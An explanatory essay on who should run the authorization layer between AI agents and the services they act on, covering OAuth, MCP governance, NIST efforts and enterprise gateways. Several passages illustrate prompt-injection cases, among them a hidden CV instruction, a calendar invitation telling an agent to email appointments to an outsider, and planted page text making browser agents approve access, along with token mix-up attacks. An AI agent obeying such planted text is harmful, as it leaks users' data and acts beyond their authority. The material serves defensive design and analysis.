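# Who should operate the mediation layer between AI agents and the systems they act on

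## What stands between an AI agent and the systems it acts on

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf. It may book a flight, pay an invoice, change a customer record or send a message. The systems it acts on mostly belong to somebody else, such as a bank, an airline or an email provider, so something has to establish which agent is calling and for whom, grant or refuse it permission, hold it to its limits and record what it does. The mediation layer is everything that does this work between the agent and the system. A broker is a service that does some or all of the work, and its operator is the organisation that runs it and decides its day-to-day cases.

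People disagree about who should operate the mediation layer because the controls that stop a hijacked agent can also block a competitor's agent. The candidates are the platform the agent acts on, a regulator or a body it directs, a foundation that publishes open standards, and the customer who uses the agent. Comparing them requires some understanding of how the layer works, and most of the technology is older than AI agents.

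An agent can act on a system in two ways. It can call an API, a published interface through which one program sends requests to another. Developers usually wrap the API as a "tool", with a description of what it does and what inputs it needs, and the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, described the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as more widely adopted than its rivals. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An agent can also operate a screen as a person would, by reading the page, clicking and typing. These agents bypass every control on the API, and a service can hardly tell their clicks from the user's.

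### One grant, step by step

Suppose Ana tells her agent to get her Thursday meeting moved to Friday. Her colleague Ben organised the meeting, so the agent has to read her calendar to find a gap and then email him to propose the new time. A large provider such as Google hosts both her calendar and her email.

She could give the agent her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out what is wrong with that: the agent has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and Ana can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program that relies on it too. OAuth is the common standard by which a user lets one service act in another without handing over a password. It involves four parties: Ana, the agent, the services that hold her calendar and mail, and an authorization server, which is the broker. A grant runs like this:

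1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, together with the agent's identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading a calendar or sending mail.
2. Ana logs in at the authorization server, so the agent never sees her password. The server shows her which scopes the agent has requested, and she approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works once. Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
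4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorization server, normally proving its own identity as it does so, and receives an access token, the credential that shows it holds the grant. The detour through a code keeps the token itself out of Ana's browser, where other software might read it. The server may add a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens later without troubling Ana.
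5. The agent presents the access token to the calendar service and then to the mail service. Each one checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and if so carries the request out.
6. The grant ends when Ana withdraws it, when the authorization server cancels it, or when the agent reports that it no longer needs the token.

Access tokens are typically "bearer" tokens, which means anyone who holds one can use it. A thief who copies Ana's token has the same access she gave the agent until the token expires.

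### What a scope covers and what it misses

How much access Ana gives the agent depends first on which scopes the service offers. Google offers many for calendars. One narrow scope shows only when she is free. Others let an app view the events on all her calendars, or view and edit them, and the broadest lets it see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar she can access. If Ana tells the agent which meeting she means, the narrow scope is enough, and the agent can't see whom else she is meeting that week.

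For mail, however, Google describes the sending scope as "Send email on your behalf". No scope on its Gmail list limits the recipient, the number of messages or what they contain. Ana wants to permit one email to Ben about Thursday, but the scope would let the agent send any email to anyone.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Ana might similarly receive a stranger's calendar invitation with a description that tells the agent to email her week's appointments to an outside address. An agent with permission to view her events reads that description while looking for a free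 slot, and it may comply. OAuth works as designed in this case, because the mail service receives a valid token with the right scope from an agent Ana approved, and so it sends the message. If she had granted only the scope that shows when she is free, the agent would never have seen the stranger's text. A narrow scope can therefore reduce the opportunities for an attack as well as the damage.

Even the consent step can fail when the agent operates the user interface itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in a page makes browser agents authorise access that was not specified in their task.

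*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap in general terms as one between the operator a scope covers, such as "transfer", and the operation a user authorises, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Finer scopes would not close it, because the possible combinations of amount and recipient multiply quickly and some values, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", do not exist until the agent has started work. Asking the user to confirm every call does not work either, because people cannot check a stream of technical requests and end up switching on automatic approval. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction to reallocate a budget into hundreds of calls within seconds.

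Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell acknowledge this problem in the standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. Scopes cannot express a request to pay 45 euros to one merchant, so they add a structured field that can carry the amount, the payee and the account. A mail provider that adopted the idea could let Ana's agent ask for permission to write only to Ben, which would have prevented the leak. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own request, and the user would be back to confirming every step. This objection is strong for a task with forty steps whose details emerge along the way. It is much weaker for Ana's task, which involves one outgoing message to a person she can name at the start. Many everyday errands are like hers.

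Their own alternative gives each service the user's task in plain language. The service uses a language model to work out which calls the task implies, accepts those, and asks the user about any others. Services also sign the values they return, so a hijacked agent cannot alter a balance or a price when passing it between services. In tests on a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls. It requires an unambiguous task, a user who reviews the task before submitting it, and a capable model at every service. It also lets each service judge what the user meant, which is a lot of power to give a platform with its own interests.

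### Five security properties

Whoever runs the layer, it should deliver five things.

Least privilege means that an agent holds only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. A general spending limit does not guarantee this. Sharma and colleagues point out that if an administrator caps an agent at $500 per transaction, the agent is still not entitled to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

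Revocation means taking back a permission. How fast it works depends on the design of the token, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, which the service must check with the authorization server each time an agent presents it, so a cancelled token can fail at its next use. In the other, the token contains its permissions, so the service can accept it without contacting the authorization server. A cancelled token may then keep working until it expires, unless there is a separate arrangement between the two servers. Issuing tokens that expire quickly limits the harm. The reference-number design is better for Ana when something goes wrong, but it also lets the operator watch every action and stop any of them.

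Access is harder to manage when one agent passes part of a job to another. Delegation is traceable if a service can see both who gave the authority and which agent is using it, through every link of the chain. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from Ana. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, and its token names them both. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain. Each handover should narrow the permissions, a rule that Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat as the defining constraint on delegated identity. They judge that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to manage longer chains. Practice is further behind, since by the figures they report only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and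 45.6% run them on shared keys. Chains also weaken revocation because, as South notes, no clear mechanism extends a cancellation to tokens that agents have already passed along offline. As a stopgap, South suggests a credential that allows only a fixed number of operations.

Audit is the ability to reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. Many services log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's, according to South, so the record of the attack on Ana would show Ana emailing her own diary to a stranger. David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack in progress, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls can reveal the attack. A log that complete would contain Ana's correspondence, so choosing who keeps it is a serious decision.

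Resistance to the "confused deputy" is the least familiar of the five. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, was allowed to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for both the company and the user but had no way to specify whose authority it was using at a given moment. He proposed using a "capability", a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The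 compiler would use the company's capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, and could not mix them up.

Ana's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds her authority and reads text from anyone who can send her an invitation. David C thinks the agent's case is worse. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it predicts the next token from all the text before it and does not firmly separate instructions from data. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises putting limits around the model that do not rely on AI. For example, he recommends a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Ana's agent could no longer send mail as Ana after reading a stranger's invitation.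 It could not write to Ben either, unless somebody separated the part that reads from the part that sends.

### Five jobs, and who might do them

The work of a gatekeeper, meaning whoever can refuse access, divides into five jobs: writing the rules, admitting agents, issuing permissions, enforcing them on each action, and hearing appeals. One body need not do them all, but in Ana's example Google does at least the first four. It defines the scopes and sorts the Gmail ones into three tiers by sensitivity. It admits apps through a verification process that gets stricter with each tier, and an app that stores data from the most restricted tier on its own servers must also pass a security assessment. Certification is this kind of decision, that an agent, app or company meets stated conditions and may be admitted. Google's authorization server issues the tokens, and its mail service checks them.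 The OAuth standard defines an error code for an app that the server will not authorise, but no procedure for appealing the refusal.

The technology doesn't require one company to do all these jobs. Under Hardt's text, the authorization server can be separate from the service it protects, and one authorization server can issue tokens that many services accept. South also recommends splitting enforcement between a component that intercepts requests and one that decides whether to permit them, so that an organisation can manage its policies in one place.

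This separation has a limit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth, despite its name, handles delegation rather than authorization. A scope records what the user approved an app to do, but the service's own server decides whether to allow each request. An independent broker could therefore issue Ana's agent a valid token and the mail provider could still reject it, unless a contract or a law required the provider to honour it.

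Four models assign the jobs differently. In the platform-owned model, the company whose system the agent acts on runs the broker under its own rules. In the regulator-specified model, a public authority, or a body that it directs, sets conditions that the platform must meet, and usually leaves the daily running to companies. The open-standard model has a foundation or similar body publish a common specification for anyone to implement. In the customer-run model, the organisation that uses the agents puts its own broker, often a gateway, between them and everything they touch. Real arrangements mix these, but in their plain forms they look like this:

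| Job | Platform-owned | Regulator-specified | Open standard | Customer-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Platform | Regulator or a body it directs | Foundation, for the common format; each operator, for its own policy | Customer |
| Admitting agents | Platform | Regulator, approved certifier or platform under set conditions | Each operator | Customer |
| Issuing permissions | Platform | Platform or licensed broker | Each operator | Customer inside its own systems; platform outside them |
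| Enforcing them on each action | Platform | Platform, under supervision | Each service | Customer's gateway, then the platform |
| Hearing appeals | Platform | Regulator or court | Each operator | Customer, for its own refusals only |

Unlike the other columns, the open-standard column mostly reads "each operator", because a standard sets rules but somebody still has to run the broker. The OAuth documents leave so much to the operator that two operators could comply fully and still treat the same agent in opposite ways. Hardt has the authorization server define the scopes and lets it ignore some or all of what an agent requests, according to its own policy. The server also controls how to interpret the structured field for payments and similar requests. Jones and colleagues leave it to the server's discretion whether a token names the agent alongside the user.

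A common standard still gives the operator less power over its customers. South warns that vendors are building their own identity systems for agents and that these work together poorly. Developers must repeat the same integration for each system, and each has its own weaknesses. The OpenID Foundation has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is sound. If brokers all accept the same requests and tokens, a customer can leave a bad one without too much work, whereas leaving a proprietary system may mean rebuilding the agent.

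The customer-run model also has problems at organisational boundaries. South finds that existing tools work well inside a single organisation, where one IT department knows every agent and system, but start to fail once an agent crosses into another. Ana, at home, has no IT department. She could pay a company to run a broker for her, but that company would then be an operator with its own interests.

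### Self-preferencing, conflict of interest and capture

An operator has a conflict of interest when it has a stake in a decision that it should make on the merits. For example, a broker that charges agents a fee for each action it approves loses the fee whenever it refuses a suspicious request, and suspending its busiest customer would cost it a great deal. This incentive is a conflict of interest even if the broker behaves impeccably.

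An operator is self-preferencing when it uses its control over access to favour its own competing product. Ana's provider, for example, might sell a scheduling assistant. If it let that assistant email her colleagues after a single approval, but showed her a security warning before every message from a rival's agent, she would probably switch to the provider's assistant, whichever of the two was safer. Such cases are hard to judge because the warning may be accurate, as outside agents can be vulnerable to prompt injection. The provider's own assistant can be vulnerable too, so it helps to check whether the provider applies the same tests and warnings to it.

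Taking the rules away from the platform does not solve the problem, because the firms that a rule-making or supervisory body should restrain can end up steering it. This is called capture, and it does not require bribery. A regulator with few engineers might borrow some from the largest platforms to write security requirements for agents. Those engineers know how their employers already work, so they would base the requirements on that, and the resulting assessment would cost more than a small developer can pay.

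## The Model Context Protocol, an open standard run by a foundation

MCP is an open standard that supplies part of the mediation layer. Before it existed, a developer who wanted an AI application to use an outside service had to write a connector for that pair, so ten applications and a hundred services could require a thousand connectors. Under MCP, each application needs one client, which sends requests, and each service needs one server, which answers them. The total falls to 110 components, and any of the applications can work with any service that accepts it.

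Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built MCP for its own teams and released it publicly in November 2024. Its competitors OpenAI and Google later adopted it. By December 2025 developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the launch announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The Model Context Protocol project counted 97 million monthly downloads of the ready-made code for building clients and servers that month. By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Download counts include many automated downloads, so they are a poor measure of how much MCP is used. More concretely, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says in the Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on Honeycomb's service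 each month.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The other two companies each contributed a smaller project. The foundation is a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In a directed fund, the Linux Foundation provides the legal home and administration, and a board drawn from the paying members decides how to spend the money.

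### How a client gets a token from a server it has never met

Ana's agent dealt with one large provider. MCP clients regularly meet servers whose operators have never heard of them, so the protocol adds several steps in front of the ordinary OAuth grant. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user has asked it to fetch a board presentation from a company file store:

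1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store's MCP server refuses the request and points to a short document about itself.
2. The assistant fetches that document, which lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts. It picks one and fetches a second document, which gives the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
3. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server. If nobody has registered it there in advance, it can use a web address as its identifier, and the authorization server reads a description of the assistant at that address.
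4. The assistant generates a secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request carries a scrambled form of the secret, the scopes the assistant wants, and the name of the MCP server where it will use the token. The user logs in and approves.
5. The authorization server returns a one-time code, usually with its own name attached. The assistant checks the name against the one it recorded before opening the browser, then exchanges the code and the unscrambled secret for an access token.
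6. The assistant repeats its original request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token names it as the intended recipient, and hands over the presentation.

The secret makes an intercepted code useless to a thief. The recipient's name in the token guards against a malicious MCP server that receives a token from a client and replays it at another server that trusts the same authorization server. Dissanayaka considers this the most common exploit in production. The protocol also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to any other service. If the file store needs a storage provider to complete the request, it has to obtain its own token there. This stops one kind of confused deputy, in which a server uses a caller's authority somewhere the caller never intended.

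None of these checks would have saved Ana from the stranger's calendar invitation, because her agent's token was valid.

The second step matters most for who runs the broker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this, follows OAuth in letting a separate organisation run the authorization server. But the service draws up the list of authorization servers it trusts. The client may choose among them, keeping separate credentials for each, but has no choice if the list has only one entry. An independent broker could therefore serve Ana only if her mail provider decided to list it. The third step gives the service's side a further veto, because the authorization server can look up an unknown client's description and still refuse to trust that client.

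### What changed in July 2026

The specification of 28 July 2026 is the largest revision since launch. Most of it concerns running Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers at scale, but the project's post on the release candidate lists six changes to authorization, and the final release added a seventh, retiring automatic registration.

| Change | Weakness or fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Clients must check the authorization server's name whenever it accompanies a code | An attacker's authorization server could trick a client into handing over a code that another server had issued |
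| Clients must tie their credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and register again if a service moves to a new one | A client could present one authorization server's credentials to another |
| Web-address identifiers replace automatic registration, which still works for now | Authorization servers had to store a record for every short-lived client that registered |
| Clients that still register automatically must state whether they are web or desktop applications | Authorization servers often took desktop applications for web ones and rejected their logins |
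| Clients that request extra scopes partway through a task must include the ones they requested before | An agent could lose an old permission when it gained a new one |
| The specification explains how to request refresh tokens from a common type of authorization server | Long tasks outlast a single access token, and clients had no clear way to ask for more |
| The specification clarifies where clients should look for an authorization server's details | Developers could read the old rule in different ways |

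The first change addresses an attack called a mix-up, to which MCP is unusually exposed. Suppose Ana connects her agent to an attacker's MCP server that offers, say, currency conversion. The agent sends her to the attacker's authorization server to log in, and that server redirects her browser to her mail provider's login page. She approves, and the mail provider issues a code. The agent expects a code from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code there together with the secret. The attacker can now exchange both for a token to Ana's mail. This mistake is possible only when an application deals with more than one authorization server, and an MCP client may deal with dozens. Under the new rule, the agent would see the mail provider's name on the code where it expected the name of the attacker's authorization server, and would stop.

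The specification requires clients to make the check but only recommends that authorization servers send their names. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client carries on as before. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) therefore overstates the protection when it says the mandatory check closes the entire class of mix-up attacks. Ana is protected if her mail provider has adopted the recommendation, which the maintainers expect to make compulsory in a later version.

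The rule on extra scopes also weakens least privilege. An agent that asks for one more permission at each stage of a long task ends up requesting all of them together, so its final token may cover far more than its final step needs. Under the alternative, the agent would keep losing permissions and interrupting its user to get them back. MCP's maintainers chose convenience, which is reasonable enough.

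Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the changes introduces a new idea. OAuth specialists had known about all these problems for years, and the release applies their solutions to a setting where one client deals with many servers. This is an advantage of building on an existing standard, but MCP also inherits whatever OAuth has not solved, as the Model Context Protocol project's roadmap of November 2026 openly acknowledges. The authorization flow assumes a person at a browser, whereas the caller is increasingly an agent running in a data centre while its user is away, or one that has started sub-agents that should have less authority than it does. The working group on agent identity was still forming in November. It plans to finish a method for tying each token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so that a stolen copy would be useless. The next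 specification is due on 30 March 2027, after the maintainers dropped a December 2026 target.

A more basic gap is that authorization is optional in MCP, so a better specification doesn't help users of servers that don't follow it. A server can offer its tools to anyone, or ask for a password-like key that the user pastes in. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

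### Who decides what goes into the protocol

The foundation's Governing Board sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. The project's maintainers, not the board, still set MCP's technical direction. The project wrote in its announcement of the donation, "For MCP little changes".

The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000, or $370,000 if they do not already belong to the Linux Foundation, and guarantees each of them a board seat. It limits the tier to eight members and lists it as unavailable. Gold members pay $200,000 for the right to nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver dues depend on headcount and start at $5,000 for a small company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free as non-voting Associates. The foundation had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to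 the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Governing Board* page lists an AWS employee as chair, a Google employee as treasurer and Shopify as the representative of the Gold members, but nobody for Block. Most of these companies sell agents, systems that agents act on, or both. The membership terms reserve no seat for the people who use agents.

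The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many web standards, that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of the W3C and another open-source foundation, and said that such money mostly pays administrators' salaries. Cornejo has a point about fees in general, but Carvalho's complaint is stronger if it concerns the cap, since a ninth company with $350,000 cannot buy what the first eight have. The complaint applies less to the protocol, because the board does not vote on it.

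The maintainers' rules concentrate power much more than the board's do. Under the Model Context Protocol project's governance document, core maintainers steer the specification and vote on changes. Above them, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The document calls the lead maintainers "benevolent dictators for life", a half-joking term from other open-source projects. Only the lead maintainers can propose an amendment to these rules, and it then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP.

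Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol, as an Anthropic employee. Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026) does the same for Den Delimarsky, who joined him as lead maintainer that April. The six other core maintainers include Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, Clare Liguori of AWS, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who also sits on the foundation's board, and Peter Alexander, also of Anthropic. Builder Daily called Liguori's appointment "a meaningful neutrality signal". It gave an Amazon employee a vote, but the final veto stayed with employees of Anthropic, which had donated the protocol.

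The Model Context Protocol project's answer to this is that membership belongs to individuals, not their employers. The proposal that set up this system lists the wish to "prevent capture by any single organization" as one reason for it. If Soria Parra left Anthropic for a competitor, he would keep the veto.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete. Lead maintainers must explain their decisions publicly, but an employer still sets a maintainer's salary and priorities, whatever the rules say about membership. The core maintainers who would have to approve a reform also serve at the lead maintainers' discretion, so LF Projects is the only check that the lead maintainers do not appoint.

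The specification has an open licence, so competitors such as Google or Microsoft could in principle copy it and develop the copy under different rules. But most of a protocol's value comes from everyone using the same one, so a company that split off would lose much of that value. The threat of a split probably deters Anthropic from gross favouritism but has little effect on small choices, such as which features come first.

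Anyone can propose a change to the standard through a formal procedure that the project introduced in July 2025. The proposer writes a proposal, finds a maintainer to sponsor it and revises it in public discussion. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote. Since the July 2026 release, a proposal that alters the standard has also needed a matching test in the project's conformance suite before it becomes final. In March 2026, the project said that having the core maintainers fully review every proposal was a bottleneck, and it planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own fields.

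The agenda is harder to influence than the procedure suggests. Proposals that fit the roadmap's five priority areas get faster review, while the rest wait longer and face "a higher bar for justification". The areas cover messaging, transport, agent identity and security, tool design, and developers' code libraries. A proposal that services must give reasons when they refuse an agent would not obviously fit any of them.

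### Who lists the servers, and who can refuse them

Users can connect an AI application to an MCP server by typing in its address, but picking one from a list is much easier. OpenAI and Anthropic can decide which servers appear on the lists inside ChatGPT and Claude, because they control those products.

MCP servers need some review because the model reads the tool descriptions they supply, so a malicious server can plant a prompt injection before the user has asked the server for anything. But the reviewing company may also sell a competing product, and a small firm that it refused on security grounds would struggle to find out whether the refusal was fair.

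Neither the authorization specification nor the governance document requires an AI company to list a server, explain a refusal or hear an appeal. The foundation's board can approve projects and spend money, but its stated powers do not extend to ChatGPT's directory or a mail provider's authorization server. So MCP opens up only the first of the five jobs, writing the rules, and only for the common format. Admission is still in private hands, since the AI company decides which servers its users can easily find and the service decides which agents it lets in.

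### Does an open protocol make a market open?

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, argues that protocol design shapes market power more immediately than regulation does. AI models are becoming interchangeable, it claims, so competition is moving to context, meaning a user's files, messages, conversation history and preferences. An assistant with more context gives better answers and attracts more users, who supply still more context. A user who switches to a rival after a year has to start again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

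An open protocol weakens this lock-in if any assistant can reach the same files and messages. It also sets the rules for who can connect to whom while the market is still forming, and software applies those rules automatically. Regulators usually act after a market has settled around a few companies.

Moure and colleagues do not think MCP is enough, and their evidence of its limits is more persuasive than their general claim. The web and email both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. MCP also reaches only what a service exposes through its API, and the service can withdraw that access. Glean makes a product that searches across a business's applications. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, which owns Slack, and the software companies Atlassian and Notion were limiting Glean's API access as they launched competing products. Other services expose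 files but withhold the user profile that makes their own assistant useful. Meta personalised its chatbot with users' Facebook and Instagram history but gave outside developers no way to fetch the same profile, even with the user's permission. OpenAI likewise kept ChatGPT's memory of a user inside ChatGPT.

In another example, Anthropic, which invented MCP, temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to Claude models when OpenAI, a competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Access to a model differs from access to a user's mail, and a company may have ordinary commercial reasons not to supply a rival. Still, the episode shows that publishing an open protocol does not commit a company to openness elsewhere in its business.

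For these reasons, the brief calls for a law that would require large platforms and the main AI companies to give accredited developers free access to a user's data, with the user's consent. It argues that this access should let an agent act as well as read. The law would also make an assistant's memory portable. Moure and colleagues expect platforms to object on security grounds, and propose accreditation, rate limits and clear liability rules in response.

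Accreditation brings back the problem that the protocol was supposed to ease, since somebody has to decide which developers qualify, and that body could become slow, expensive or captured. The brief says little about who it should be. Its argument is strongest when it claims only that a common protocol makes it easy for a new assistant to connect wherever it is welcome, and so makes a legal right to connect more valuable. MCP's record supports that claim. The protocol saves developers from building a separate integration for every service, but they would still need the legal right to reach services that choose not to cooperate.

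### The US government as convenor

No American authority has claimed the power to create such a right for agents through standards work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, brings companies together and publishes voluntary guidance. It does this work on agents under its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on securing agents, and TinyFish reported that listening sessions would follow in April.

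The project closest to the mediation layer belongs to another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed it in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would demonstrate how an organisation can identify agents, limit their authority, link them to the people they act for and log what they do. MCP and OAuth come first in the list of standards under consideration. NIST would publish a practice guide with worked examples and share what it learned with the bodies that maintain the standards.

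TinyFish had warned that if few practitioners took part, the result would reflect how things should work on paper. Turnout, at least, was high, with more than 600 formal responses according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the project's staff, draws on those comments. Most of the problems it describes are old ones, such as shared passwords and users who approve requests without reading them. Developers give agents permanent keys and leave the keys in configuration files and logs. The post also points to a risk in MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user for more information partway through a task. A server could use the feature to ask for a password, which MCP's documentation warns against.

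Progress since then has been slow. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, and it accepts further feedback with no deadline. The demonstration was still being planned in November.

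Its scope may matter more than its pace. Booth and colleagues confine the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has some control over both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, and agents that serve individuals or the public, to possible later phases. Starting with the easier case is sensible, and the guide could help companies that run their own brokers, but it would not cover when Ana's mail provider should admit a competitor's agent.

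## Companies that run their own gateway for agents

A broker is easiest to run inside a company, because the same organisation employs the users, chooses the agents and pays for many of the systems the agents act on. The company usually already has an identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID that checks who employees are when they sign in and confirms their identity to the company's other applications. In the customer-run model, the company also uses this provider to control which agents may reach which systems, and a gateway then checks each call.

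Suppose Ana's employer gives her an AI assistant that works with the company's project tracker, design tool and document store. Under MCP's ordinary authorization, she and each of her colleagues would have to approve every connection themselves. The security team could not apply one policy to all these connections, and when someone left, it would have to cut off their access to each service separately. Employees could also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

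### Who issues which token

MCP has an optional extension for this situation, which the project declared stable on 18 June 2026 in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026). The project's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, describes a chain of three credentials. For Ana and the project tracker, it works like this:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant with her work account. The identity provider gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
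2. The assistant returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the tracker. The provider checks the employer's policy, which may depend on Ana's role, the groups she belongs to and the conditions of her sign-in. If the policy forbids access, the assistant receives an error and the process ends.
3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a second signed statement, called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). It names Ana, the assistant and the one authorization server that should accept it. It also has an expiry time and can list scopes.
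4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server. That server checks the signature, recipient and expiry time, works out which of its accounts is Ana's, and issues an access token.
5. The assistant uses the access token to call the tracker's MCP server.

Ana signs in once and never sees a consent screen, because an administrator has already consented for whole groups of staff. The Agentic AI Foundation calls asking each user to consent "the wrong model" for a company. That is reasonable for business data, but it means Ana can't refuse access herself. If she doesn't want the assistant reading her messages in the company chat, she has to persuade the IT department.

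Like any outside broker, the employer cannot make a service accept its agents. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard beneath the extension, lets the service's authorization server reject an ID-JAG or grant fewer scopes than the ID-JAG lists. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, says it still issues its own tokens after checking the customer's assertion, and describes the feature as serving "approved clients like Claude". The employer does have an advantage over Ana at home, because it pays Atlassian and can threaten to stop.

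Revoking an employee's access at the identity provider certainly stops MCP clients from getting new tokens immediately, but a token that the tracker has already issued may keep working until it expires. The documentation's statement that revocation takes effect immediately across all MCP clients may therefore not hold for existing tokens. Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* points out that services can shorten the lifetime of these tokens with no loss of productivity, since the assistant can get a new one without interrupting Ana.

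### What a gateway adds

The extension determines only whether Ana's assistant may reach the tracker, a limit that Obot, a gateway vendor, also notes. Because every call passes through a gateway, it can also examine what the assistant does there, which the extension does not.

A gateway can also monitor an agent's activity across several services. In the attack on Ana's calendar, the mail service received only a valid request to send an email. A gateway would have recorded that the agent read a stranger's invitation and then tried to write to an outside address, so it could have blocked the email or asked Ana to confirm it. This technique, called taint tracking, labels material from untrusted sources and follows it through the task. The gateway can run these checks in ordinary code, which planted instructions cannot override.

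A company's gateway can also limit the number of calls an agent makes. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) surveys several such designs, including one by Parakhin that replaces a token's time limit with a limit on calls. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a five-minute token can make up to 3,000 calls after someone tries to revoke its access. If its credential needs renewal every 20 calls, it can make at most 20, however fast it works. Parakhin reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations.

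A company can use its gateway's logs to trace a task from the employee who started it through every agent that handled part of it, while the identity provider's log shows only who could connect to what. The full trace matters when each step is legitimate but the result is not. Tallam, who works for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza, gives the example of two agents that each retrieve a dataset they may read, and a third that combines the datasets into something the user has no right to see. In one study Tallam cites, an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 enterprise scenarios. A gateway that checks each call separately would miss this attack.

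Filtering is less dependable because the gateway has to recognise planted instructions in tool descriptions and incoming documents, and secrets in outgoing messages. Another study in Tallam's survey examined more than 177,000 MCP tools and found that no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats it identified, while a combination covered 91%.

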